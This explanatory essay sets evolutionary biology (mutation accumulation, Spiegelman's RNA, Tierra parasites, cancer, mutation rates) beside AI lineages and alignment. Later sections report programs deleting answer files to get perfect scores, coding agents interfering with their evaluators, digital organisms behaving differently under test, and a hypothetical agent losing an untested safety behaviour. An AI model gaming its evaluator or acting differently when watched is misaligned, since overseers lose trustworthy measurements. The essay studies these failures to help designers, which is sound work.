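Small populations also produce fewer beneficial mutations, which could offset the damage from harmful ones. Mawass and colleagues call this shortage "mutational drought". In their main model, which takes the effects of harmful mutations from human data, a population in a stable environment needs about 3,700 individuals to avoid a long-term decline. When a population near this size shrinks slightly, the lost gain from beneficial mutations is 85 per cent as large as the added damage from harmful ones. If environmental change also lowers fitness by 10 per cent over about 6,000 generations, the population needs about 4,700 individuals, and the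 shortage of beneficial mutations becomes the larger problem.

### What recombination can repair

φ6, the virus in Burch and Chao's experiment, has a genome in three separate segments. Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*, review experiments in which researchers repeatedly started new populations from a single, randomly chosen virus particle. This made drift much stronger than selection, and fitness fell over successive transfers.

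When two of these viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can receive segments from both. Suppose one parent has a damaged large segment and the other has a damaged medium one. If the segments mix at random, a quarter of the offspring receive neither damaged segment, and another quarter receive both. Selection favours the undamaged offspring and removes the doubly damaged ones. Early experiments with φ6 confirmed that this exchange can reverse the ratchet.

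A small amount of recombination may be enough to prevent mutations from accumulating. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* models plants that reproduce mostly without sex. In a population of 1,000, recombination at a rate of 6 per cent restored the least mutated class within one generation cycle. Without recombination, the estimated time between successive losses of the least mutated class ranged from 32 to 3,570 generations.

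Bacteria can take up DNA from dead cells, although this DNA carries more harmful mutations on average than DNA from living cells. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds that such transfers still stop the ratchet if they are frequent enough, and that larger populations need fewer of them.

Recombination cannot repair a gene that is broken in every individual, because no intact copy remains to exchange. Very weakly harmful mutations can also arise too fast for recombination to help. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* models gut bacteria in this situation. Fitness declined in the model even with a population of a billion and a generously high recombination rate, because selection for the repaired genomes was too weak to keep up with new mutations.

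### Functions that selection no longer tests

A function that makes no difference to reproduction disappears at the rate at which copying breaks it, whatever the population size. A larger population produces more broken copies, but each one has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over, so the two effects cancel out.

Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* on glucose since 1988. Early on, they lost the ability to use ribose, and this loss sped up their growth on glucose, a trade-off that biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Other unused abilities could have disappeared through similar trade-offs or through the accumulation of mutations that had no effect on growth on glucose. Losses from trade-offs should be rapid and similar across populations, while losses from accumulation should be slower and greater in mutators, populations whose faulty DNA repair raises their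 mutation rate about a hundredfold.

After 20,000 generations, Cooper and Lenski measured the bacteria's respiration on many foods. They found rapid, parallel declines that were not significantly greater in the mutators, and concluded that trade-offs were the main cause. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test and found a decline even on glucose, which the bacteria were known to have become better at using, so they measured growth rates directly. Each case in the table compares one strain on one food with the ancestor.

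| Strains | Cases of faster growth | Cases of slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| All, 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All, 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| Normal mutation rate, 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators, 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |

The late decline and the gap between mutators and other strains both suggest that accumulated mutations were the cause. An experiment at a lower temperature supports this, since cooling can partly compensate for the protein instability that mutations cause. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, mutators grew again in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had stopped growing entirely, compared with 6 of 23 such cases for other strains.

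The bacteria may have used some of the foods at least a little. They excrete acetate, and growth on acetate improved in nearly all populations. One mutator strain, which feeds on the remains of dead cells, escaped the general decline. Selection was probably still acting on its ability to use several foods.

Both mechanisms operated in these populations, at different times. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, attributes most of the early changes to side effects of selection, which broadened some abilities and narrowed others. Leiby and Marx add that finding the cause of a particular loss would require testing the mutations involved one at a time.

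The bacteria also lost some of their defences. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* tested 15 antibiotics that the populations had not encountered during the experiment. Evolved bacteria had become more sensitive than their ancestor ten times as often as they had become more resistant.

In yeast, selection itself removed an unused ability. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* reports that yeast in a constant environment adapted by losing the signalling that lets cells respond to change. Three mutants favoured in that environment did worse than their ancestor when starved.

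An untested function can survive if it shares code with a tested one. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes digital organisms that could perform several logic operations but were rewarded only for EQU. The descendants of two ancestors lost most of their unrewarded operations, but every population kept OR. Populations that performed EQU better often performed OR better too.

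### Noise, elitism and archives in evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms often have small effective populations. If an algorithm scores 1,000 variants but breeds from only five, any property that the score doesn't measure drifts roughly as it would in a population of five.

For properties that the score does measure, the selection rule strongly affects how many variants stay free of harmful mutations. Suppose the algorithm draws variants at random in pairs and copies the one with the higher score. If a share *x* of the population has no harmful mutations, the winner of a pair is mutation-free with probability 2*x* − *x*². A share e^(−*U*) of copies gains no new harmful mutations, so the mutation-free share settles at 2 − e^*U*. At *U* = 0.2, this is 78 per cent, even if each mutation lowers the score by only 2 per cent. If variants instead left copies in proportion to their scores,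 fewer than one in 10,000 would be mutation-free.

This protection depends on accurate scores, because noisy scores make reproduction depend on luck, much as drift does. Suppose one program can solve 52 per cent of all possible tasks and another 50 per cent, and the evaluator compares them on a random sample of tasks, breaking ties at random. The better program wins 51 per cent of contests with a single task, 61 per cent with 100 tasks and 99.8 per cent with 10,000. Each variant takes part in an average of two contests per generation, so with a single task the better program leaves an average of 1.02 copies while it is rare. In a population of 20, this 2 per cent advantage is smaller than 1/*N* (5 per cent), so drift largely determines which program survives.

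Elitism, which always keeps a copy of the best-scoring variant, stops the ratchet for whatever the score measures, provided that scores are exact. When scores are noisy, the variant it keeps may only have been lucky. If 100 programs can each solve half of all tasks and the evaluator tests each on a sample of 100, the best score will be about 62. If the algorithm keeps that score, a later program that can solve 55 per cent of tasks has only about a 7 per cent chance of beating it. Retesting the best variant every generation corrects an inflated score, but a better program may then lose its place after one unlucky test.

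An archive keeps earlier variants available for breeding, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A lineage can recover a lost function this way only if the archive still holds an ancestor with the function intact and the algorithm breeds from it. If the score does not measure the function, selection does not favor that ancestor for having it.

A safety property that the test doesn't measure can be lost in the same way as an unused function in bacteria. Suppose engineers want a coding agent to ask before it deletes files, but none of the evaluator's tasks involves deletion. If each round of copying and mutation has a 1 per cent chance of breaking this behaviour and nothing restores it, a lineage has a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for 100 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of keeping it for 300. More accurate scores and a larger population would not improve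 these odds. Elitism preserves the behaviour only until a mutated variant with a higher score takes over.

The behaviour would disappear much faster if asking took time and the evaluator rewarded speed. In pairwise contests with exact scores, even a slightly faster variant almost doubles in number each generation while it is rare. Variants that do not ask could therefore grow from one in 1,000 to 64 per cent of the population in ten generations.

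Occasional testing can protect the behaviour. Suppose each evaluation has a one-in-50 chance of including a deletion, and the algorithm discards any variant that deletes files without asking. Losing the behaviour then lowers fitness by 2 per cent on average. In a large population, selection of this strength preserves the behaviour if fewer than 2 per cent of offspring lose it through mutation and asking doesn't otherwise reduce fitness. In a population of 20, the same test would be too rare to outweigh drift.

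## When selection rewards something other than the intended function

Selection removes a function if variants without it leave more descendants, even when copying is faithful and the population is large. Stronger selection removes it sooner. A virus lost a function this way in a test tube in the 1960s.

### Viral RNA selected for speed

The virus Qβ infects bacteria. An enzyme called a replicase copies its genome, which is a strand of RNA. In 1965 the biologist Sol Spiegelman mixed viral RNA with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA, let the RNA multiply, and used a little of the product to start the next tube. After fifteen transfers, almost none of the original RNA remained. The copies still produced virus particles as well as natural RNA did, according to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*.

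Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen if the RNA only had to multiply as fast as possible. They supplied the replicase, so the RNA no longer needed genes for the enzyme or for the virus's coat, only the sequences that let the enzyme recognise and copy it. Each new tube received 8 per cent of the previous one, so a variant that multiplied less than 12.5-fold per tube became rarer. They also cut the time allowed per tube from 20 minutes to 5 over the experiment, which favoured the molecules that finished copying first.

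The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer, and by the ninth they produced no RNA of the original size. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its genome. It built new RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original did, and because each molecule was 17 per cent as long, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast.

The shortened molecule replicated very well, whereas random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete replication, so random damage doesn't explain this result. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. A molecule without the genes took less time to copy, so the covariance between infectivity and fitness in Price's equation was negative. The fifteen transfers of 1965 also suggest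 that copying with this enzyme does not alone destroy infectivity so quickly, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

Spiegelman's group changed the selection criterion by adding a little ethidium bromide, which partly blocks replication. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three point mutations and resisted the chemical better than the original did.

Mills and colleagues froze a sample from every transfer and could restart the experiment from any of them. They could not have chosen which sample to thaw from the growth rate alone, because it kept improving after infectivity was lost.

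### Parasites among replicators

Outside the test tube, where no experimenter supplies replicase, an RNA molecule that has lost the gene for it can multiply only if other molecules provide the enzyme. Biologists call such a molecule a parasite because it gets copied without helping to copy others.

Parasites are a problem for one proposed solution to Eigen's paradox. In the 1970s Eigen and Schuster suggested that several short molecules could together hold more information than any one of them could maintain alone. In their hypercycle each molecule helps to copy the next, and the last helps to copy the first. Let *xᵢ* be the amount of member *i*, and *kᵢ* the rate at which the member before it copies it. Each molecule of member *i* then multiplies at rate *kᵢxᵢ₋₁*, minus a rate of dilution that is the same for all. Suppose a mutant of member *i* gets copied at rate *k′* instead. If *r* is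 the ratio of mutants to originals, the dilution cancels out and

$$\frac{d\ln r}{dt}=(k'-k_i)\,x_{i-1}$$

The mutant spreads whenever *k′* is greater than *kᵢ*, meaning it is easier to copy than member *i*. The equation does not include how well the mutant copies the next member, so a mutant that is slightly easier to copy but gives no help will replace member *i*. The next member then has no helper, the rest of the cycle fails in turn, and eventually nothing is left to copy the parasite. The British biologist John Maynard Smith raised this objection in 1979. The hypercycle does resist parasites that are harder to copy than the members they compete with, but mutation can also produce parasites that are easier to copy.

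Colizzi and Hogeweg explain that the objection holds when the molecules mix freely. Compartments can prevent the collapse, and so can patterns, such as spiral or travelling waves, that form when molecules stay near where they were made. Parasites in such a pattern tend to end up among other parasites, where nothing can copy them, while molecules that copy each other spread into empty space.

Parasites can also persist without destroying their hosts. *RNA World Modeling* describes a laboratory system in which host RNA encodes its own Qβ replicase and parasitic RNA uses that enzyme to replicate. The two populations rose and fell in regular cycles as new hosts and new parasites replaced the dominant ones.

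The ecologist Tom Ray saw similar changes in Tierra, a digital world that he started in 1990 with a single program of 80 instructions. The program copies itself, and its descendants compete for memory and processor time. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can run its neighbours' code. Each program finds the parts of its own code by looking for short patterns. One pattern marks the start of the copying routine and another marks the end of the program, and changing a single bit turns the first into the second. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring without a copying routine. These offspring can still reproduce by running the routine of a complete program nearby, and they have only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

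These parasites could not replace their hosts entirely because they needed a host within a few hundred instructions, and the original program and the 45-instruction parasite settled into a stable cycle. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites evolved to overcome it. Hyper-parasites appeared next and drove the parasites extinct by diverting their processors into copying the hyper-parasites' own code. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, which cheats later invaded. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

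### Selection at two levels

Compartments protect molecules that help each other because selection acts on the compartments as well as on the molecules inside. Price's equation can separate the two. Take groups of equal size, and let *z* be 1 for an individual that cooperates and 0 for one that cheats. Write *Z* for a group's share of cooperators and *W* for its average fitness. If copying is faithful, the overall share of cooperators changes by

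$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z)}{\bar W}+\frac{E[\,\mathrm{Cov}_g(w,z)\,]}{\bar W}$$

The first term is selection between groups. The second is selection within them, where Cov*g* is the covariance among the members of one group.

Suppose a share *p* of a group cooperates, and cooperators have fitness 1 + *p* while cheats have 1.2 + *p*. Everyone benefits from cooperative neighbours, but a cheat always does better than a cooperator in the same group. The table shows one generation for two groups in which half of all individuals cooperate.

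| Share of cooperators in each group | Selection between groups | Selection within groups | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.031 | 46.9% |
| 90% and 10% | +0.080 | −0.011 | 56.9% |
| 100% and 0% | +0.125 | 0 | 62.5% |

In the second case, the share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 90 to 89.1 per cent in one and from 10 to 8.6 per cent in the other. The overall share still rises because the more cooperative group grows faster.

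This advantage is temporary unless new groups that differ from one another keep forming, because cheats keep gaining inside every mixed group. In a model that Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter published in 1987, compartments grow and divide, and chance gives some daughter compartments a better mixture of molecules than others. Random sampling can destroy a function in a small population, but here it helps to preserve one. Starting each group from a single individual is more effective still, because the group then contains no cheats unless mutation produces them.

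### Cancer

Most animals begin as a single fertilised egg, so their cells start out genetically alike. Mutations later make them differ, which allows selection among them. A cell that keeps dividing past the normal limits leaves more descendants than its neighbours, even though its growth may kill the animal. Its descendants often stop doing the specialised work of their tissue, since that work doesn't help them multiply.

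A mutant cell needs only a small reproductive advantage to produce a tumour. In a stable tissue, each dividing stem cell leaves one stem cell on average. A mutant that leaves 1.1 could grow from one cell to a billion, roughly a cubic centimetre of tumour, in about 217 rounds of division, or just over four years at one round a week. Real tumours grow less regularly, and many die out early.

Selection between animals works in the opposite direction. An animal that dies of cancer before it has finished reproducing leaves fewer offspring, so selection favours inherited defences against cancer. It favours defences against cancers of old age only weakly, because those cancers barely reduce the number of offspring.

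The damage is also limited because each animal starts as a single cell. A tumour's mutations are normally absent from eggs and sperm, so they die with the animal, and selection among cells begins again from nearly uniform cells in the next generation. A few cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils have escaped this limit because their cells pass from one animal to another, so these cell lineages outlive the animals they arose in.

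Animals therefore keep cooperative cells over many generations even though selection inside each body works against them. A lineage of programs would have similar protection if engineers started every new version from a tested copy, but not if new versions came from whichever copies had multiplied most during use.

### High scores without the intended behaviour

In an evolutionary algorithm, the selection criterion is supposed to represent what the designer wants. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, hoping they would learn to walk. He scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. As Lehman and colleagues recount, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures settle before measuring their speed.

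GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to a program and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the test then gave every variant a perfect score, so selection could no longer distinguish working programs from broken ones. Coding agents that rewrite themselves have since interfered with their evaluators too.

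Charles Ofria's case is harder to attribute to a carelessly chosen score. He was studying robustness in digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Each time an organism mutated, the software measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

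Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but replication rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently under test then no longer helped. The organisms need not have represented the test or had a goal of deceiving anyone, because any mutation that lowered speed during the test and raised it elsewhere would have spread.

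These cases do not show how often evaluators fail, because Lehman and colleagues collected them by asking researchers for surprising stories. They received more than 90 and published 27. They think a gap between the intended criterion and the actual one is probably the most common kind of surprise. Researchers could usually close the gap once they had found it, but they could seldom find it from the score and had to look at what the evolved creatures and programs were doing.

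Sharing code with a tested function preserved OR in digital organisms, and it can protect even a function that selection opposes. In another experiment, digital organisms could secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours at a cost to themselves. When researchers raised the cost, most populations soon stopped secreting the molecule, but some continued in every repeat of the experiment. In those populations, the genes for secretion overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion usually damaged metabolism too. Designers might similarly protect a behaviour by building it into code that the evaluator already tests.

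### The argument from human evolution

Human evolution is the standard example of selection producing agents whose goals differ from the selection criterion. Selection favoured people with higher inclusive fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, whether through their own children or by helping relatives. Yet people rarely choose what to do by working out how to spread their genes.

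Hubinger and colleagues use this example to explain how training might go wrong. Most organisms, such as plants, respond in fixed ways that selection has tuned. Human brains also search for ways to achieve goals, which lets people do things that selection never tested, such as building computers. When circumstances change, people act on the goals in their brains, because selection doesn't directly control what a living person decides, including whether to have children.

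In the paper, an outer alignment problem is a mismatch between the programmers' intention and the training criterion. An inner alignment problem is a mismatch between that criterion and the trained system's goal. Sims's falling creatures illustrate the first, and humans are meant to illustrate the second. Repairing the evaluator worked for Sims, but it would not be enough to fix an inner alignment problem if the agent's goal and the criterion agreed in every test.

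In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An existence proof needs only one case, but human evolution happened once, so the analogy cannot show how often training would produce such a mismatch.

Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that human evolution is not evidence about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI capabilities jump and alignment methods stop working. Evolution changes genes once per generation, while each brain learns throughout life. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and most of what it has learned disappears at death. Pope estimates that if culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic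 evolution. Human abilities therefore rose suddenly once culture could accumulate. AI developers adjust the trained model directly, whereas evolution adjusts only the brain's starting conditions and leaves billions of learning steps unsupervised.

Pope also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than the usual account's single system, which evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. A person born today learns from today's environment, so differences between ancient and modern behaviour do not show how one trained model would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

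This is a good objection to comparing human history with the deployment of a single trained model, but it has less force for a lineage. Each descendant starts from inherited code and then learns or acts in its own surroundings, so the question is whether the same inheritance still produces the same function when those surroundings change. Agents that inherit code and prompts but gather their own experience fit this description fairly well. They differ from humans in that developers can inspect them, interrupt them and choose what they pass on.

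*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. It would exclude most arguments by analogy, because it rejects any case whose mechanism is understood and does not apply directly to AI. Pope can still be right about the specific mechanism. A known difference in mechanism should make a comparison count for less, and how much less depends on whether the difference affects the conclusion.

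A different reply, *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, argues that inclusive fitness was never the target. Suppose a breeder prefers light-coloured moths. The gene variant for lightness leaves 45 copies for each one in the parents' generation, and the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. These fitness figures measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness, but the breeder is selecting for colour, not fitness. In nature, the favoured traits change with the environment. Dark moths did better than light ones in England's polluted cities, and light moths recovered when the air became cleaner.

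On this view, selection gave humans several separate desires, including for sex, for children and for protecting the young, and people still have them. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers. If engineers always selected an AI system for the same behaviour, it might therefore keep to that behaviour more reliably than humans have kept to their many competing aims.

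The reply shows that humans did not abandon everything selection had favoured. A designer who wanted the behaviours themselves, such as caring for children, would find them largely intact, but one who had rewarded them only because they led to many descendants could be disappointed. Designers who use evaluators are often in the second position, since passing a set of tests matters mainly as a sign that a program will work elsewhere. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve neural networks that learned which objects were food and which were poison. Because food and poison always alternated, selection under a constant criterion preserved networks that ignored the objects and reversed their response after each reward, a rule that worked only in that order.

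*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the human case by results. Human intelligence has enormously increased the number of people, and there are no known remains of earlier species that became too intelligent to reproduce. The population growth is strong evidence that human goals have served reproduction well so far. The lack of remains is weaker evidence, because a short-lived civilisation might leave few traces after tens of millions of years. Birth rates in many countries have also fallen below the level needed to maintain the population. That decline is too recent to show whether human goals will continue to diverge from reproductive success, since selection will favour any inherited tendency to have more children under modern conditions.

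## How organisms and algorithms control their own mutation

A lineage's mutation rate is partly inherited. In living things it depends on many genes, including those for the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, and these genes mutate too. Gene variants that raise the mutation rate are called mutators, and those that lower it are called antimutators. Selection among these variants can change how faithfully a lineage copies everything else it passes on.

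### Why selection usually lowers the mutation rate

A mutator may do little to the individual that carries it. Most of its cost comes from the harmful mutations that it causes in descendants. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, express this cost as a product of three quantities. Δ*U* is the number of extra harmful mutations per offspring, *s* is the loss of fitness from each, and *t* is the average number of generations for which a new mutation stays with the mutator that caused it:

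$$\text{cost}\approx \Delta U\,s\,t$$

Without recombination, a mutation that lowers fitness by *s* stays with its mutator until selection removes them both, which takes about 1/*s* generations. A mutation that lowers fitness by 10 per cent lasts about ten generations and one that lowers it by 1 per cent lasts about a hundred, so both do the same total damage. The mutator therefore lowers fitness by Δ*U*, the increase in the harmful mutation rate, however harmful each mutation is.

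Recombination can separate a mutation from the mutator gene that caused it after about two generations. This reduces the mutator's fitness disadvantage to roughly 2*s*Δ*U*, where *s* is the fitness lost per mutation and Δ*U* is the mutator's increase in the harmful mutation rate. If each mutation lowers fitness by 7 per cent, selection on the mutation rate is about seven times weaker than it is without recombination. In simulations by Lafond and colleagues, an antimutator, which lowers the mutation rate, was 6.4 times as likely to take over an asexual population as a sexual one. Programs that copy themselves whole, without exchanging code, resemble the asexual case.

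### Why the rate does not reach zero

Accurate copying may take more time or energy. More accurate versions of the enzyme that copies HIV's genome tend to work more slowly, and researchers have found a similar trade-off between accuracy and fitness in vesicular stomatitis virus. Lafond and colleagues know of no well-supported examples of such trade-offs outside RNA viruses. Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, doubt that the extra time or energy matters much in cells. Copying the genome generally takes less than 1 per cent of a cell's energy, and bacteria with larger genomes do not divide more slowly.

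Lynch proposed the drift-barrier hypothesis in 2010. It holds that as the mutation rate falls, each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations, until the benefit is too small for selection to outweigh chance. Suppose that one offspring in 1,000 of an asexual organism gains a harmful mutation. An antimutator that halves this rate raises fitness by 0.0005. Selection can favour three successive halvings in a population of 10,000, and nine in a population of a million, before the benefit of the next falls below 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size. Mutations are also more likely to break a repair gene than to improve it, so mutation tends to push the rate back up.

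The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in larger populations. Humans gain about 12 mutations per billion symbols of DNA in each generation, while *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, gains about 0.008. Across bacteria, single-celled organisms with nuclei, plants and animals, Lynch and colleagues found that effective population size accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in the number of mutations in protein-coding DNA, with both on logarithmic scales. Some of this correlation may come from their method, which estimated effective population size by dividing genetic diversity by the mutation rate. If the estimated mutation rate is too high, the estimated population size will be too low.

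The pattern is less clear among animals. de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* that mutation rates per generation differ only about tenfold across animals whose generation times differ a thousandfold. Long-lived species tend to have small populations, which should raise their rates. But a mutator that adds mutations every year also does more damage in a species that takes longer to reproduce, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Lafond and colleagues describe an analysis of vertebrates by Weinstein and Roy (2026), which found that generation time influenced both population size and mutation rate, and that population size had no separate effect on mutation rate.

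*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* argues that selection holds mutation rates well above the drift barrier. Deleting a single yeast gene, *PSP2*, cut the rate by 42 per cent. Yeast could evidently copy its DNA more accurately, although losing the gene may be harmful in other ways. Bacteria can also become more accurate. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, populations of *E. coli* without one of their main repair systems evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

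### Mutators in Lenski's bacteria

Six of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* had become mutators by 50,000 generations. *Changing Mutation Rates*, the experiment's own account, explains how this happened even though the higher mutation rate lowered fitness. The ancestor gained about 0.0005 mutations per genome per generation. The mutators' rate is a hundred times higher, at 0.05, so about 95 per cent of their offspring still have no new mutation. Only some mutations are harmful, and the estimated loss of fitness is about 1 per cent.

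A mutation that disables any one of about a dozen repair genes can produce a mutator. Such mutations occur in one in a million to one in 100,000 cells per generation, and selection removes mutators at about 1 per cent per generation. This balance keeps mutators at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the population.

If mutators make up 0.05 per cent of the population, and each is a hundred times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation, then mutators produce it about 5 per cent of the time. The bacteria do not exchange DNA, so the broken repair gene spreads with the beneficial mutation, which is called hitchhiking. After 14 beneficial mutations have spread, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. Mutators are then hard to displace, because once they make up half the population, they are a hundred times as likely as the normal cells to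 produce the next beneficial mutation.

The advantage of a high mutation rate shrinks as the bacteria adapt and run out of large improvements, but harmful mutations continue to reduce fitness. Wielgoss and colleagues traced this reversal in one population in *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (2013). A mutation in the repair gene *mutT* had raised the population's mutation rate about 150-fold. Two competing lineages then independently acquired changes in another repair gene, *mutY*, that cut the rate by 40 to 60 per cent. Halving the rate avoids a fitness loss of about half a per cent. The lineage still produces about 50 times as many beneficial mutations as one with the ancestral rate, which may be why the rate fell only part of the way.

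Another population returned almost to its original mutation rate. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, traced its earlier high rate to a six-letter sequence repeated three times in a row in the repair gene *mutL*. Copying enzymes often slip on such repeats. A fourth copy of the sequence, first detected at 2,250 generations, disabled the gene. Losing the extra copy repaired it, and the repaired version had taken over by 42,250 generations. The rate also fell clearly in two other mutator populations.

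A higher mutation rate can determine whether a population survives a new threat. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, researchers exposed 20 lines of *E. coli* to rising concentrations of ethanol for about two years. Eight came to tolerate 7 per cent or more, while the other 12 repeatedly died out at lower concentrations. The researchers attribute the eight lines' tolerance to high mutation rates. But the benefit of a higher rate has a limit. *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* compared 12 mutator strains exposed to five antibiotics. Resistance rose roughly in proportion to the mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate, which adapted markedly more slowly.

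Mutators can also lose traits under weak selection while improving those under strong selection. Couce, Caudwell and colleagues (2017), in *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment*, looked for signs that selection had removed harmful mutations. Between two strains that had diverged in nature, a mutation that left a protein unchanged was 16.6 times as likely to appear as one that altered it. In Lenski's mutators, the signs of selection were much weaker than the effects of some types of mutation occurring more often than others. Fitness still kept rising, because a few beneficial mutations carried many mildly harmful ones with them.

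### Proofreading and long genomes

Cells copy DNA in stages that each remove most of the remaining errors. Sniegowski (2017) gives typical rates of one error per 100,000 symbols for the copying enzyme alone, one per 10 million after proofreading, and one per billion after repair. At these rates, copying the six billion symbols in a human cell would leave 60,000 errors per division with the enzyme alone and six after proofreading and repair.

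Proofreading happens during copying. A wrong symbol fits the template badly, so the enzyme stalls, and the end of the new strand moves into a second site that cuts the wrong symbol off. Copying then resumes. Mismatch repair follows, when other proteins scan the finished double strand for pairs that do not fit. The repair must target the new strand, because picking a strand at random would change the original to match the error about half the time. In *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new one briefly lacks, and the repair enzymes replace a stretch of the untagged strand.

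Most RNA viruses do not proofread the copies they make of their genomes, and those genomes are short. This is expected if the longest genome that selection can maintain is inversely proportional to the error rate. The poliovirus genome has about 7,500 symbols. Coronavirus genomes have about 30,000, and coronaviruses make a protein that cuts mismatched symbols from the end of a growing strand. Their close relatives with genomes above about 20,000 symbols generally have this protein too, while relatives with about 15,000 do not.

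This pattern suggests that proofreading allowed coronavirus genomes to grow, but it may not be necessary. Some coronaviruses survive without it. Petrone and colleagues (2024) also described a distant relative of the dengue virus that has a genome of about 40,000 symbols and no known way of correcting errors.

### Antibody maturation

Raising the mutation rate in only a few places can provide variety without damaging the rest of the genome. Some disease-causing bacteria have highly mutable stretches of DNA called contingency loci. Canino-Koning and colleagues explain that small insertions or deletions in these loci change the activity of nearby genes, so the bacteria can switch between forms as the host's immune system responds.

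Vertebrates use targeted mutation to improve their antibodies, the proteins that bind to viruses, bacteria and other foreign material. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies. Each antibody has variable regions, which determine what it binds, and a constant region, which determines how the rest of the immune system responds. A young B cell assembles the genes for its antibody's variable regions by joining DNA segments more or less at random. During an infection, B cells whose antibodies bind the pathogen gather and multiply in germinal centres, structures found mostly in the lymph nodes and spleen.

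An enzyme called AID then changes some C bases in the DNA of the variable regions into U, which does not belong in DNA. Inaccurate repair turns many of these changes into lasting mutations. The rate is about one mutation per 1,000 base pairs per division, roughly a million times the normal rate. The variable regions of one antibody span about 700 base pairs, so a cell gains on average 0.7 mutations there per division. The same rate across the whole genome would cause about six million mutations per division.

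The mutated B cells next compete for foreign material held on the surface of other cells. A B cell whose antibody binds strongly captures more of it, breaks it up and displays the fragments. Helper T cells, a different kind of white blood cell, recognise the fragments and signal the B cells that display the most to keep dividing. B cells that get no help usually die. The survivors mutate and compete again, and over several weeks binding can become a hundred or more times stronger. T cells do not mutate their receptors during this process, so a B cell cannot get help by changing the T cells that select it.

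Mutation mostly spares the constant region, so an antibody can change what it binds while keeping its effect on the rest of the immune system. Mutations become rarer with distance from the start of the gene, which partly protects the constant region, and accurate repair protects it further. In *Two levels of protection for the B cell genome during somatic hypermutation*, Liu and colleagues (2008) found that the enzyme AID also acts on many other active genes in mouse B cells, but that repair usually restores the original sequence.

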